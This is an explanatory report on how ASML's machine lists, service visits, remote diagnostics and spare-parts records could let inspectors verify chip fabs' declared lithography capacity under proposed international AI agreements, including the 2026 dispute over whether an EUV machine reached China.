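# What ASML's service and remote diagnostics reveal about the use of lithography machines

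## Lithography scanners and what a fab would declare

ASML is a Dutch company that builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Every fab (a factory that makes chips) needs lithography machines, and no other company makes the kind that prints the finest patterns. After delivery, ASML's engineers install and repair the machines, and the company supplies spare parts and can use the machines' data to diagnose faults remotely. Through this work ASML learns where its machines are, a good deal about how heavily they are used, and possibly something about what they make.

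The processors that train and run large AI models come from a small number of fabs, and several researchers have proposed international agreements under which inspectors would check how many such chips a fab can produce. The fab or its government would declare a capacity, and the inspectors would need evidence to check it. ASML's records could supply that evidence, depending on how lithography works and what the declaration contains.

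### How a scanner prints a layer

Modern fabs do this work with scanners. A scanner holds a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of one chip design, and projects the pattern onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image, usually by a factor of four. The image covers a small rectangle of the wafer, called a field, of at most 26 by 33 millimetres. The reticle and wafer move in step past a slit of light until the light has swept the whole field. The scanner then moves the wafer and prints the same pattern on the next field, repeating this until it has covered the wafer, which has room for somewhat under a hundred fields. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the company's main production model for the finest layers handles 220 wafers an hour, or about one every sixteen seconds.

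Printing is one step in a cycle. The fab deposits a film of material on the wafer, coats it with photoresist, exposes it in the scanner, then bakes and develops the resist to fix the pattern. Next it etches away the material that the resist leaves bare, sometimes implants ions to change the silicon's electrical properties, and strips off the remaining resist. Each cycle produces one layer. A chip is a stack of layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above them, and an advanced processor has dozens. The same wafer therefore returns to the scanners dozens of times, and ASML says the whole process can take up to six months.

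An exposure pass is one trip of one wafer through a scanner to print one pattern. Scanners process wafers in exposure passes, but fabs usually state their capacity in wafer starts, the number of new wafers they begin to process in a month. Converting between the two requires knowing how many passes each wafer needs, which varies a great deal.

It varies mainly because scanners differ in how fine a pattern they can print. The limit follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

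CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, and engineers lower it with better resists, lighting and reticles. Two families of scanner matter for advanced chips. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to about 1.35. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses and a reflective reticle. Most have a numerical aperture of 0.33. If k₁ is 0.3, a demanding value, the immersion machine can print features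 of about 43 nanometres and the EUV machine can print features of about 12 nanometres.

Fabs that own both kinds of scanner use EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for the others, which are the majority even in advanced chips. A fab without EUV can still go below 43 nanometres, but it needs more passes. Suppose a layer consists of parallel lines that repeat every 30 nanometres. An EUV scanner can print them all in one pass. An immersion scanner would blur them together, but it can print lines that repeat every 90 nanometres. So the fab splits the pattern across three reticles, each with every third line, and exposes and etches the wafer in three passes, with each set of lines shifted by 30 nanometres from the last. A slight misalignment between passes can ruin the chip.

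This is the simplest form of multiple patterning. In another version, the fab prints widely spaced lines once, grows thin walls of material along both edges of each line, and uses the walls as the pattern. Further passes are then needed only to cut the lines to length. EUV sometimes requires multiple patterning too, and ASML promotes its newest EUV machines, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55, partly as a way to avoid double and triple patterning. The number of passes a layer takes therefore depends on the fab's equipment and methods as well as on the chip, so an outsider who knows only which chip a fab makes cannot look the number up.

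### Makers, buyers and service

ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. In immersion DUV it has one established competitor, Nikon of Japan, while Canon, also Japanese, makes simpler machines for coarser layers. The two large groups of buyers are makers of logic chips and makers of memory chips. Logic chipmakers produce processors, either to their own designs, as Intel does, or as foundries that manufacture other firms' designs, as Taiwan's TSMC does. Memory chipmakers include SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An AI chip usually combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of the ordinary working memory in computers, so a declaration that covered only logic fabs would miss part of the supply.

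A scanner depends on its maker for as long as it runs, which can be decades. Besides repairs and parts, ASML provides the control software, which uses measurements from printed wafers to correct the settings for each exposure. ASML states that its machines could not print the small features of advanced chips without such software. The company also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster or more accurate. About 95 percent of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and it plans to support one model from the early 1990s until at least 2035. Over that time, fabs sell many machines they no longer need.

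This creates two problems for a declaration of capacity. A list of first buyers goes out of date, because the machines outlast their first owners' need for them. And a count of machines is not enough to show how fast they run. The production model that handles 220 wafers an hour is 37 percent faster than the one before it, and ASML upgraded some machines to that speed after they were installed in customers' fabs. The 220 figure is itself slightly uncertain, since the chief executive gives it as 230 elsewhere in the same report.

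### What the proposals ask of fabs

No international AI inspectorate exists, and governments have only begun to discuss one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission, in a joint statement of 22 September 2026, asked United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards for advanced AI and verify compliance. The Netherlands, ASML's home, signed. The United States and China did not, nor did Japan, where ASML's competitors are based. The demands Stanciuc lists concern AI models and their testing and do not mention chip factories.

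The ideas for fabs come from researchers instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track the production of AI chips in some way, but only three include inspections of fabs, and two would cap production. The case for starting at the fab is that chips become harder to follow later. The paper notes that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried about secret fabs for now. They judge that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build covertly today, though they expect this obstacle to weaken if dangerous AI comes to require less computing power.

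Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closest to the idea of a capacity declaration. They propose that key firms in the chip supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. Inspectors would then use cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews to check, among other things, that fabs "have the manufacturing capacity claimed" and are not carrying out unauthorised production. The scale looks manageable, as fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart do not say which unit a fab would use to declare its capacity, or what an inspector would compare the claim with.

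In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines, or the floor area, to put an upper bound on the chips a fab can make. They also argue that an inspector who finds EUV scanners can tell fairly easily what kinds of chip the site can produce. This is sound, but the absence of EUV scanners is weaker evidence, because a fab without them may be printing fine layers by multiple patterning. The upper bound also covers phone chips as well as AI chips, and a fab that runs at half speed makes far fewer chips than the bound allows. Wasil and colleagues name concealed manufacturing capability as the way to evade inspection.

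Concealment is where Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, goes into most detail. He imagines a treaty under which states report the existence, locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of AI chips "and of the machines that make them". He then works through the ways to cheat:

- A fab could declare its machines honestly and understate what they produce. Against this he suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply, a watch on the fab's purchases of materials, and permanent monitoring of what leaves the site.
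- It could keep undeclared machines inside a declared fab. Inspectors would look for them, compare the building with its declared layout and monitor suppliers for sales that nobody reported.
- A state could build a fab in secret. Here he relies on satellites and other intelligence, on suppliers' sales records, and on inspections at short notice of suspicious sites.

ASML is one of the suppliers such a scheme would have to monitor, and its scanners already log their own work. Baker presents the scheme as a hypothetical, not a policy suggestion, to show that methods from nuclear arms control could carry over. But in his history of those methods, an early system for verifying that states were not building nuclear weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

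There is also a draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American organisation that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they reach a declared data centre. Where monitoring is not feasible, production would stop. Any transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need approval. Transfers between member states would need a consensus of the executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The council could also limit the total number of AI chips made in a year, to prevent any country from building up spare production capacity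 and then leaving the agreement. The draft leaves the methods for monitoring a fab to an annex that has not been written.

### A model declaration

None of these proposals contains a form that a fab could fill in. Put together, however, they imply one with five items.

| Item | What the fab would state | Proposal it draws on most |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and locations | Model, serial number, upgrades and site of every scanner | Baker |
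| Process types | The generations of chip it makes, and the EUV and immersion passes each needs | Wasil and colleagues |
| Wafer starts | New wafers begun each month, by process type | Scher and Thiergart |
| Utilisation | The share of available time in which each scanner is processing wafers | Baker |
| Output of AI chips | Finished AI chips, by design | Scher and colleagues |

Scher and Thiergart's "capacity claimed" can be measured in wafer starts. The fab would also have to declare its process types, because multiple patterning changes how much scanner work each wafer needs. Ten thousand wafers a month is a different load on the scanners in a fab that uses EUV than in one that prints the same layers with three immersion passes each. The process also determines whether an agreement applies to the fab. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, counts a chip as advanced if it is made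 on a 28-nanometre or newer process, a definition that covers many fabs that have never made an AI chip.

A scanner's availability is the share of time in which it is fit to run, and its utilisation is the share of that available time in which it is processing wafers. Time down for repair lowers availability, while time spent ready but without wafers to expose lowers utilisation. The distinction matters for an agreement meant to guard against a sudden breakout, because a fab with low utilisation could raise its output quickly without buying new machines.

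An inspectorate would most want to know a fab's output of AI chips, but this is also the item furthest removed from lithography. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities (2025)* suggests that inspections could check whether a fab keeps to a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. Either check requires inspectors to tell AI chips from other chips, which seems possible if they have the design or the finished product. Foundries see much of the designs they manufacture, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* points out, and outside analysts can take finished chips apart. Scher and colleagues add that current AI chips stand out by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. But the memory joins the processor only at packaging, after the wafer's last pass through the scanners, and some of the chips printed on any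 wafer do not work.

The five items also constrain one another. The machines and their utilisation limit the number of exposure passes in a month, and the process types determine how many passes each wafer needs, so a fab that understates its wafer starts has to falsify at least one other entry to keep the declaration consistent. An inspectorate could therefore catch a careless lie from the declaration alone. If a fab left out a scanner and all the wafers it exposes, however, the remaining entries would still be consistent, and the inspectorate would need a list of machines from someone other than the fab to detect the omission.

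## ASML's count of its machines and the 2026 dispute over China

ASML keeps a list of this kind for its EUV machines. In June 2026 the company used it to rebut a suspicion in Washington that one of those machines had reached China. An inspectorate would have to decide, as American officials did then, how far to trust ASML's account of where its machines are.

### The records a machine leaves

No single organisation holds the full history of a machine. Each event in its life produces different records, in different hands.

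| Event | Records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Order, contract, invoice, serial number | ASML and the customer |
| Export licence | Application with the goods, end user and stated end use; the decision | ASML and the Dutch licensing authority |
| Shipment | Packing lists, air freight papers, export and import declarations | ASML, its carriers, customs at both ends |
| Installation | Installation reports, acceptance tests | ASML and the customer |
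| Move to another site | Service order if ASML does the work; customs declarations if the machine crosses a border | The owner; sometimes ASML and customs |
| Retirement | Entry in the owner's accounts; ASML's own list, if ASML hears of it | The owner and usually ASML |

The licence file is the most official of these records, but it describes only a plan. Dutch officials judge each application by the nature of the goods, the stated end use and the end user. ASML (2025) told the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur that its role is limited to applying for a licence when an export from the Netherlands needs one, and that the government decides. The company added that a supplier cannot judge for itself whether a Chinese chipmaker belongs under export controls. The file gives the machine's intended destination when it left the Netherlands, and would not normally change if the owner moved the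 machine to another building five years later.

Many machines have no licence file. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure, but tightened controls on the more advanced DUV machines only in September 2023. Late that year it also withdrew part of a licence for two DUV models bound for China. The foreign ministry publishes a list of licences granted, which Nieuwsuur (2025) mentioned in its questions to the ministry, but the list cannot include exports that never needed a licence.

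Customs offices record border crossings whether or not the goods need a licence. But they record consignments, and one EUV machine is split into many. It weighs 180 tonnes, has about 100,000 components and travels on several planes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. Published trade statistics are even less detailed, because the six-digit customs code that countries share groups scanners with etching machines and other chipmaking equipment.

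Moves within a country leave the fewest records. If a chipmaker trucks a scanner from one of its fabs to another, the machine doesn't go through customs and the Dutch government has no role. The owner knows about the move, and ASML knows if its engineers did the work or later service the machine at the new site.

ASML publishes far less data about its machines than it holds. Its results give the number of systems sold by type and the value of system sales by region, but not the number of machines in each fab. Regional sales are a poor substitute because prices differ widely between models. DUV-related exports to China made up about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, but nobody can work out from that figure how many machines arrived, or at which fabs. In November 2024 the China committee of the US House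 of Representatives asked five technology companies, including ASML, for sensitive details of their exports. Dassen (2024), in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, a set of questions in the Dutch parliament, asked the government what it thought of the request.

### The claim that a machine had reached China

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it the same day. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, reports a statement to Reuters in which the company said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any "component, module or equipment specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

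ASML also circulated a longer response in an internal presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", according to Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware reported that ASML counted 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, none of them in China. ASML argued that it can detect interruptions and abnormal activity because the machines communicate with it continuously, and that a customer cannot dismantle, transport and reinstall one without its direct help. It told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 machines. The Economist reported that ASML also said its own engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs.

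The American side disclosed much less. Several senior officials, speaking anonymously, told Bloomberg they had information that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV machines, including specialised systems for transporting them. They declined to show any evidence because it was too sensitive. Gore-Langton writes that the officials treated the alleged exports as a sign that ASML was not acting in good faith. ASML also denied these exports. Bloomberg repeatedly asked the Commerce Department whether there was proof, but the department did not answer. The United States had voiced similar suspicions before, again without producing evidence.

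Liu (2026) reported in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some observers ridiculed the idea because the machine is so large and needs so much installation, calibration and support. People briefed on the American claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a complete machine had gone to China, but some believed that related components could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected that the real issue was ASML's DUV business in China, most of which is legal.

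The Dutch government defended its export controls without vouching for ASML. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, went to Washington in late June to argue that the Netherlands enforces them strictly, and on 2 July he told The Economist that his government was not investigating the allegation at that time. The next day, an internal foreign ministry note, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), described Bloomberg's article as a report of rumours ("geruchten"). A week later, in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that the authorities act when they see grounds for enforcement and that there were none at that point. He would not reveal whether the United States had shared any information and declined to assess ASML's statement in public, so he left unclear whether the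 Dutch government, which was best placed to check the company's account, had done so.

Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) reported in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that there was still no public evidence for the claim at the end of July. The wider dispute continued over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April. It would block sales of DUV machines to China and restrict ASML's servicing, spare parts and software for those already there. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls, after which the United States could apply its rules to their companies directly. In November the Dutch government called the bill's application to ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

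### How well ASML's claims hold up

Bloomberg remarked that ASML had to prove a negative. For complete machines this is easier than it sounds, because only ASML sells them. If it has built 340 machines and all 340 are in other countries, none is in China. A visitor with a list of serial numbers could check each machine. This would not require China's cooperation, because the visits would be to the fabs and research centres of ASML's customers, which are few and mostly in countries friendly to the United States.

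However, the check would have to cover every location. If one machine were missing and an inspectorate visited 34 of the 340 locations at random, it would have a one in ten chance of discovering the gap. If ten machines were missing, the same number of visits would find at least one gap about two times in three. Sampling can therefore catch large-scale diversion, but it would probably miss the loss of a single machine, which is what Lutnick was worried about.

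An inspectorate would also have to verify the total of 340. Anyone can make a rough check by adding up the EUV units in ASML's annual results, though the sum may be off by a few because the company sometimes ships a machine in one period and counts the revenue in another. Suppliers could provide a better check. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors for every EUV machine, so its deliveries, excluding spares, should match the number of machines ASML has built.

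The categories in ASML's count are less clear than the total. The 314 machines in operation and the 26 retired ones add up to exactly 340, the number ASML has produced, according to The Economist. This leaves no room for machines in crates or halfway through installation, although ASML delivers new ones throughout the year. SMIC, China's largest foundry, also bought an EUV machine that it never received. Tom's Hardware reports that the machine is still in the Netherlands, though a list of buyers would place it in China. It is unclear whether ASML counts it as operating, retired or neither. None of this suggests that a machine is missing, and ASML may simply use "in operation" loosely. But an inspectorate would need exact definitions to reconcile the list with what it found on site.

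The 26 retired machines deserve more attention than they received. A retired machine has no production to interrupt and presumably sends no data, so ASML's monitoring offers little protection. Its owner might store it, scrap it or break it up for parts, and the press accounts do not explain what happened to any of the 26. Even a machine in pieces can help someone build another. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype EUV machine. According to Gilli and colleagues, they did so partly by reverse-engineering older machines and studying their components, though those machines may not have included any of the 26. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip.

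ASML's connection to the machines still in operation supports a narrower claim than the company made. When a machine stops sending data, ASML learns when that happened and where the machine last stood, but not where it goes next, because a thief would have no reason to reconnect it to ASML's network. Maintenance or a network fault can also interrupt the data. ASML would have to follow up to discover a theft. Taking apart and shipping a machine of this size takes long enough for ASML to call the customer and send an engineer, who would find the machine missing. The useful record for an inspectorate would therefore be a log of every long interruption, with the customer's explanation and the date when someone from ASML next saw the machine.

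Moving a machine without ASML would be harder for a customer that wanted to print wafers with it again than for one that only wanted to study it. To print wafers, the machine would have to be taken apart, moved and reassembled, then work within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom. ASML's claim is strong for this use, though slightly weaker than it was before some of its former engineers went to work on China's own EUV project. A machine meant only for study could suffer a good deal of damage and still be useful. Gilli and colleagues argue that access to one could speed up learning about its components and subsystems, but would not transfer the experience, supplier relationships and maintenance skills needed to reproduce and run it competitively. A stolen machine that cannot run would add nothing to a country's present capacity, though it might help the country build its own machines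 years later.

The denial about components has the least support from ASML's list. At 100,000 components each, 340 machines contain 34 million, not counting spares, and no one could account for all of them by visiting fabs. The denial is also narrowly worded. It covers only what ASML shipped itself, which leaves out anything that went through a supplier or dealer, and only items "specially designed" for use in an EUV machine, which leaves out parts that EUV and DUV machines share. A system for transporting EUV machines is arguably not for use *in* one, so the officials' allegation and the denial about components could both be true. ASML's broader denial of the alleged exports does cover such a system, but the company has offered no record that outsiders could use to confirm it.

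The same account from an independent source might have settled the matter, at least for complete machines. But ASML compiled the list, controlled access to it and had a great deal to lose from a different answer, since by its own description breaking export rules has serious consequences. The American officials were not neutral either. They were accusing ASML while Congress considered a bill to restrict its business in China, and according to The Economist, some European officials and executives suspected that Washington wanted to pressure the company into moving more of its work to the United States. Each side held information that it would not show the other. No third party had both the right to compare ASML's list with the machines on its customers' floors and a duty to report the result to both governments. A body with that right could also have received the American evidence in confidence,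 and might have learned from it whether to look for a whole machine or a crate of parts.

### DUV machines and the second-hand market

Many of the reasons the EUV list is persuasive do not apply to DUV machines. China alone has hundreds of DUV machines. ASML has sold them for decades, Nikon makes them too, and many are simple enough for a capable owner to keep running with less help from the maker. A missing DUV scanner would also stand out less, because it is a much smaller fraction of the installed base than one EUV scanner is of 314.

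Resale is the largest gap in the location records. A chipmaker that replaces a scanner may sell it back to ASML, which refurbishes and resells used systems, and ASML's record then continues without a break. The chipmaker may also sell it to another chipmaker or to a dealer, who might store it for a year, strip it for parts or sell it abroad. If a fab in Japan sold an old scanner to a dealer in South Korea, who then sold it to a fab in China, the machine would never pass through the Netherlands, so the Dutch authorities would ordinarily have no export to license. Japanese, Korean and Chinese customs would each see part of the route. ASML might learn of the new owner only when that owner asked for a repair, a part or a software update, and an owner who used an independent service firm might never contact ASML.

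ASML probably follows most of these machines in some way, since it reports what share of its older systems is still in use and could hardly do so if it had lost track of half of them. But it could know that a machine is in use without knowing its address. For older machines, the list would be more informative if each entry gave the date on which ASML last confirmed the location and how it did so. An engineer's visit last month is much better evidence of where a machine is now than an invoice from 2009.

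The DUV list is therefore better evidence that a machine is present than that it is absent. If ASML repaired a scanner at a fab in March and the fab's declaration for that month omits it, the inspectorate has found an error or a lie. But a fab with no scanner in ASML's records may still have bought one second-hand. The MATCH Act could widen this gap in ASML's records by reducing service visits and parts orders in China, which would give ASML fewer chances to confirm where its DUV machines are.

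ASML's list will not include machines made by other companies. In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that China would begin large-scale production of immersion DUV machines for several Chinese chipmakers, according to NL Times' *ASML stocks fall after reports of China producing advanced chip machines* (2026). Sterling, in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, also wrote of China's launch of a homegrown advanced lithography machine. To count such machines, an inspectorate would need the Chinese maker's records or would have to find the machines itself.

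## What service engineers and parts orders show

A service engineer who visits a machine can see where it is and whether it is running, finds out how it has behaved since the last visit, and orders replacements for any worn parts. ASML keeps records of these visits and orders. An inspectorate could use both to estimate how heavily a fab uses its scanners, which it could not do from a list of their locations.

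### The work and the people who do it

ASML's customer support staff install machines in customers' fabs and qualify them, testing that they meet their specification before production starts. They then maintain, repair and upgrade the machines and teach customers to run them. According to ASML's job description *Field Service Engineer*, an engineer in Dalian, China, collects information about a fault, decides how to tackle it, and replaces parts or adjusts settings. For planned work, the customer agrees to a set period of machine time, and the engineer must have the parts, tools and instructions ready when it starts. If a customer wants to move a machine, ASML offers to plan the move, supply the engineers and refurbish the machine as part of the same job.

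ASML's *Our business strategy* follows one engineer, Edison Alameda, through a working day in Chandler, Arizona. He starts at seven by reading the pass-down report, in which the previous shift describes customers' problems from the last 12 hours and what it did about them. By eight he is preparing to brief the customer. When an EUV machine is down, first-line engineers work on it inside the fab while Alameda studies its data remotely and coordinates the repair. If they cannot solve the problem, second-line engineers step in, some of whom specialize in one part of the machine. Alameda specializes in positioning, which covers the stages that move the wafer and the reticle. He says his team and its colleagues resolve about 95 percent of issues locally. When they lack people or skills, he turns to ASML's regional support network, and the hardest faults presumably reach the developers at headquarters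 in Veldhoven.

In ASML's *Field Service Engineer* advertisement for Wuxi, another Chinese city, a junior engineer works under supervision and hands problems to experienced first-line colleagues. Engineers at every level have to record their findings in pass-downs, work orders and field service reports.

ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees and more than 60 locations in Asia, Europe and North America, including factories and offices. ASML's *Tax Report 2025* lists only 6,689 employees under sales and support, so the company probably counts many service engineers under operations. The support staff is likely to grow. When ASML announced about 1,700 job cuts in January 2026, it said customer support would continue to expand, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026).

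### What an engineer learns on a visit

To service a lithography machine, an engineer has to know its model, configuration, upgrades and fault history, and how long its wearing parts have run. An inspectorate could compare most of this directly with a fab's declaration. If the fab declared an older, slower model than the one the engineer repaired, the service report would reveal the error. The hours on a part also roughly indicate how much the machine has been used.

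Fabs usually group their scanners, so an engineer who comes to repair one walks past several others and may notice a machine added since an earlier visit, floor space prepared for another, or a new clean room under construction. This could help detect undeclared machines inside a declared fab, one of the ways to cheat that Baker described. But the engineer sees only part of the site and may never enter the next building. An idle scanner is also hard to interpret, because it may lack wafers or be waiting for service.

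Fabs normally withhold product names, customer names and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). An engineer can repair a wafer stage without knowing any of these, and can check the repair with test wafers. Alameda says he builds his case from the data he needs and respects the sensitivity of the customer's information.

ASML's applications specialists are more involved in production than its service engineers. They gather information from customers to tune ASML's products to each customer's requirements, and ASML says it uses benchmark studies and monitoring software to find lost productivity in a fab. An inspectorate interested in utilisation would probably learn more from the specialists, but the fab would have more reason to object.

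### Parts as a measure of use

Some parts of a lithography machine wear out with use, while others deteriorate with age. In an immersion scanner, the laser's discharge chamber lasts for a limited number of pulses, and the table that holds the wafer wears as wafers are loaded and unloaded. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second in ASML's latest commercial sources, and stray tin gradually dulls the mirror that collects the light. Electronics can fail even when the machine isn't printing. If a fab doubles the time its scanners spend exposing similar wafers, it should need about twice as many laser chambers, but not twice as many circuit boards.

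ASML's accounts support the link in a general way. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes higher revenue from service and upgrades in 2025 mainly to a larger installed base and heavier use of the machines. The revenue figure combines these effects, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the growth came from heavier use.

The location of ASML's spare parts is another clue to how heavily a fab uses its machines. *Closing the Gap* (Stip, Aerts and van Houtum, 2022) describes a network in which two global warehouses supply many local ones. ASML's service contracts guarantee a certain availability, and the company pays a penalty if it misses the target. ASML can serve a fab with low utilisation and a lenient contract from a more distant warehouse, but it wants one close by if utilisation is high and the contract is strict. If the local warehouse lacks a part, ASML looks in others in the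 region, then sends an emergency shipment from elsewhere, and as a last resort takes the part from one of its own factories. ASML says it meets more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours.

A well-stocked warehouse beside a fab suggests that the customer expects to run its machines heavily, or at least that it has paid for quick repairs. ASML has more than 50 local service warehouses and outsources them to logistics companies, according to Randstad's job advertisement *Warehouse manager*. An inspectorate could compare these independent companies' delivery records with ASML's own.

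But the stocks also reflect ASML's policies, which change. *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (Lamghari-Idrissi, van Hugten and colleagues, 2022) describes a reform that began in 2017, when customers had become more concerned about rare but very long stoppages. ASML changed how it measured its service and how it planned its stocks of parts and tools. It piloted the new approach, then extended it to machines worldwide in 2020. The number of extremely long stoppages fell by 20 percent, which by the study's estimate is worth €1.5 billion a year to the chip industry.

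Two of the study's four authors worked at ASML, and once the reform covered the whole installed base, no customers were left on the old system to compare against. The euro figure is also an estimate. But the count of stoppages matters more to an inspectorate, because it shows that ASML tracks long interruptions across its customers and could use those records to check the availability a fab declares. The reform also makes the parts record harder to interpret. A warehouse may have held more parts in 2020 than in 2016 because ASML wanted to prevent long stoppages, even if the fabs it served were no busier.

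### Other reasons to order parts

Random variation in part failures can hide a modest change in use. Suppose a fab runs its scanners 25 percent harder, and its wearing parts still fail at random but 25 percent more often. If it replaced 144 parts in the year before the change, it should replace about 180 in the year after. The increase of 36 is twice the standard error of the difference, which is 18, so it is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. ASML classes a part as in high demand if it receives 24 or more requests a year, so an analyst would usually have to combine many kinds of part to reach such counts.

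Even ASML has trouble predicting which parts its machines will need. Stip and colleagues simulated eight local warehouses and compared the results with the company's plan. When they used the real history of requests, the share of requests that a warehouse could fill from its own stock fell short of the plan by 13 percent on average. The shortfall was only about 4 percent when they used requests generated from the forecast instead. Some warehouses stocked parts that few engineers asked for while lacking others that were in high demand. An inspectorate with less information than ASML should expect its predictions of parts demand to be less accurate.

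Many other causes can change the number of orders while a fab's output stays the same.

| Cause | Effect on orders | Record that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The fab builds up its own stock | Sudden rise | Worn parts that come back to ASML |
| Machines age | Slow rise | Age and fault history of each machine |
| The fab replaces parts before they fail | Early rise, then fewer urgent orders | Maintenance plans and work orders |
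| ASML introduces a more durable part | Lasting fall, sometimes after a burst of replacements | Part numbers and upgrade notices |
| A new part arrives defective | Second order for one repair | The engineer's report |
| The fab buys from dealers | Fall | Parts that engineers find in the machine |

A more durable part can greatly reduce orders even when production hasn't changed. In *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy*, Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues (2023) modelled a part that ASML had redesigned, using figures normalised to 100 machines. Across those machines, the old version failed 16 times a year and the new one twice. If ASML fitted the new version only when an old one failed, the expected failures over ten years dropped from 160 to 90. Anyone who used orders for this part to measure production would conclude that the fabs had cut their output by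 more than 40 percent. ASML could also offer the new version at once, but on average only 14 of 100 customers accepted a replacement before the old part failed. Even those 14 would add almost a normal year's orders in a short time.

Stockpiling is the most likely source of a false alarm in China, where fabs have reason to fear that new export controls will cut off their supply. An inspectorate could test for it by comparing the parts a fab buys with the worn parts it returns. ASML repairs and reuses many of the parts customers return, and a fab has no worn part to send back until it installs the new one. If a fab bought 50 laser modules and sent back 20 old ones, the other 30 new modules might well be in storage. Szarszewski found in *Predictive Analytics of Defective Machinery Parts in Reverse Supply Chain* that ASML could forecast monthly returns with low error, so a large departure from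 the usual flow should stand out. The test would fail if a fab kept its worn parts or had them repaired locally.

Suppliers' sales records, which Baker relied on to find secret fabs, have a similar problem further up the supply chain. When a component goes out of production, a company may place one large final order to cover years of repairs. *Using installed base and lifecycle information* (Knofius, 2014) studies this decision at ASML. Such an order would make the supplier's sales surge even though no fab had used more parts.

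The parts record is therefore more useful for disproving a claim of very low use than for telling 80 percent utilisation from 90 percent. If a fab says that a scanner stood idle for a year, but engineers replaced two worn laser chambers in it that year, the fab would have to explain the replacements. To check such a claim, the inspectorate would need the serial number of the machine in which each part was fitted, as well as the total that the fab ordered.

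### Parts for a Chinese military institute

A dispute in December 2025 showed how little one can learn about a machine's use from an order. The television programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML's customers in 2024 included companies and institutes with links to China's defence industry. The report used Chinese trade data, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2025). One shipment went to the 24th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence conglomerate. Techzine wrote that the institute, in Chongqing, says it houses China's only national laboratory for military computer chips.

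Nieuwsuur described the item to the Dutch foreign ministry as a part for adjusting a chip machine, and said experts considered it crucial to the machine's operation. ASML replied that the goods on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence, and that it never shares information about customers. The ministry said a part can be necessary for a machine and still be exempt, because controls do little good when the part is easy to buy elsewhere. It also said exporters to China have no duty to report a suspected military use of such goods unless it involves weapons of mass destruction, though many companies report it anyway.

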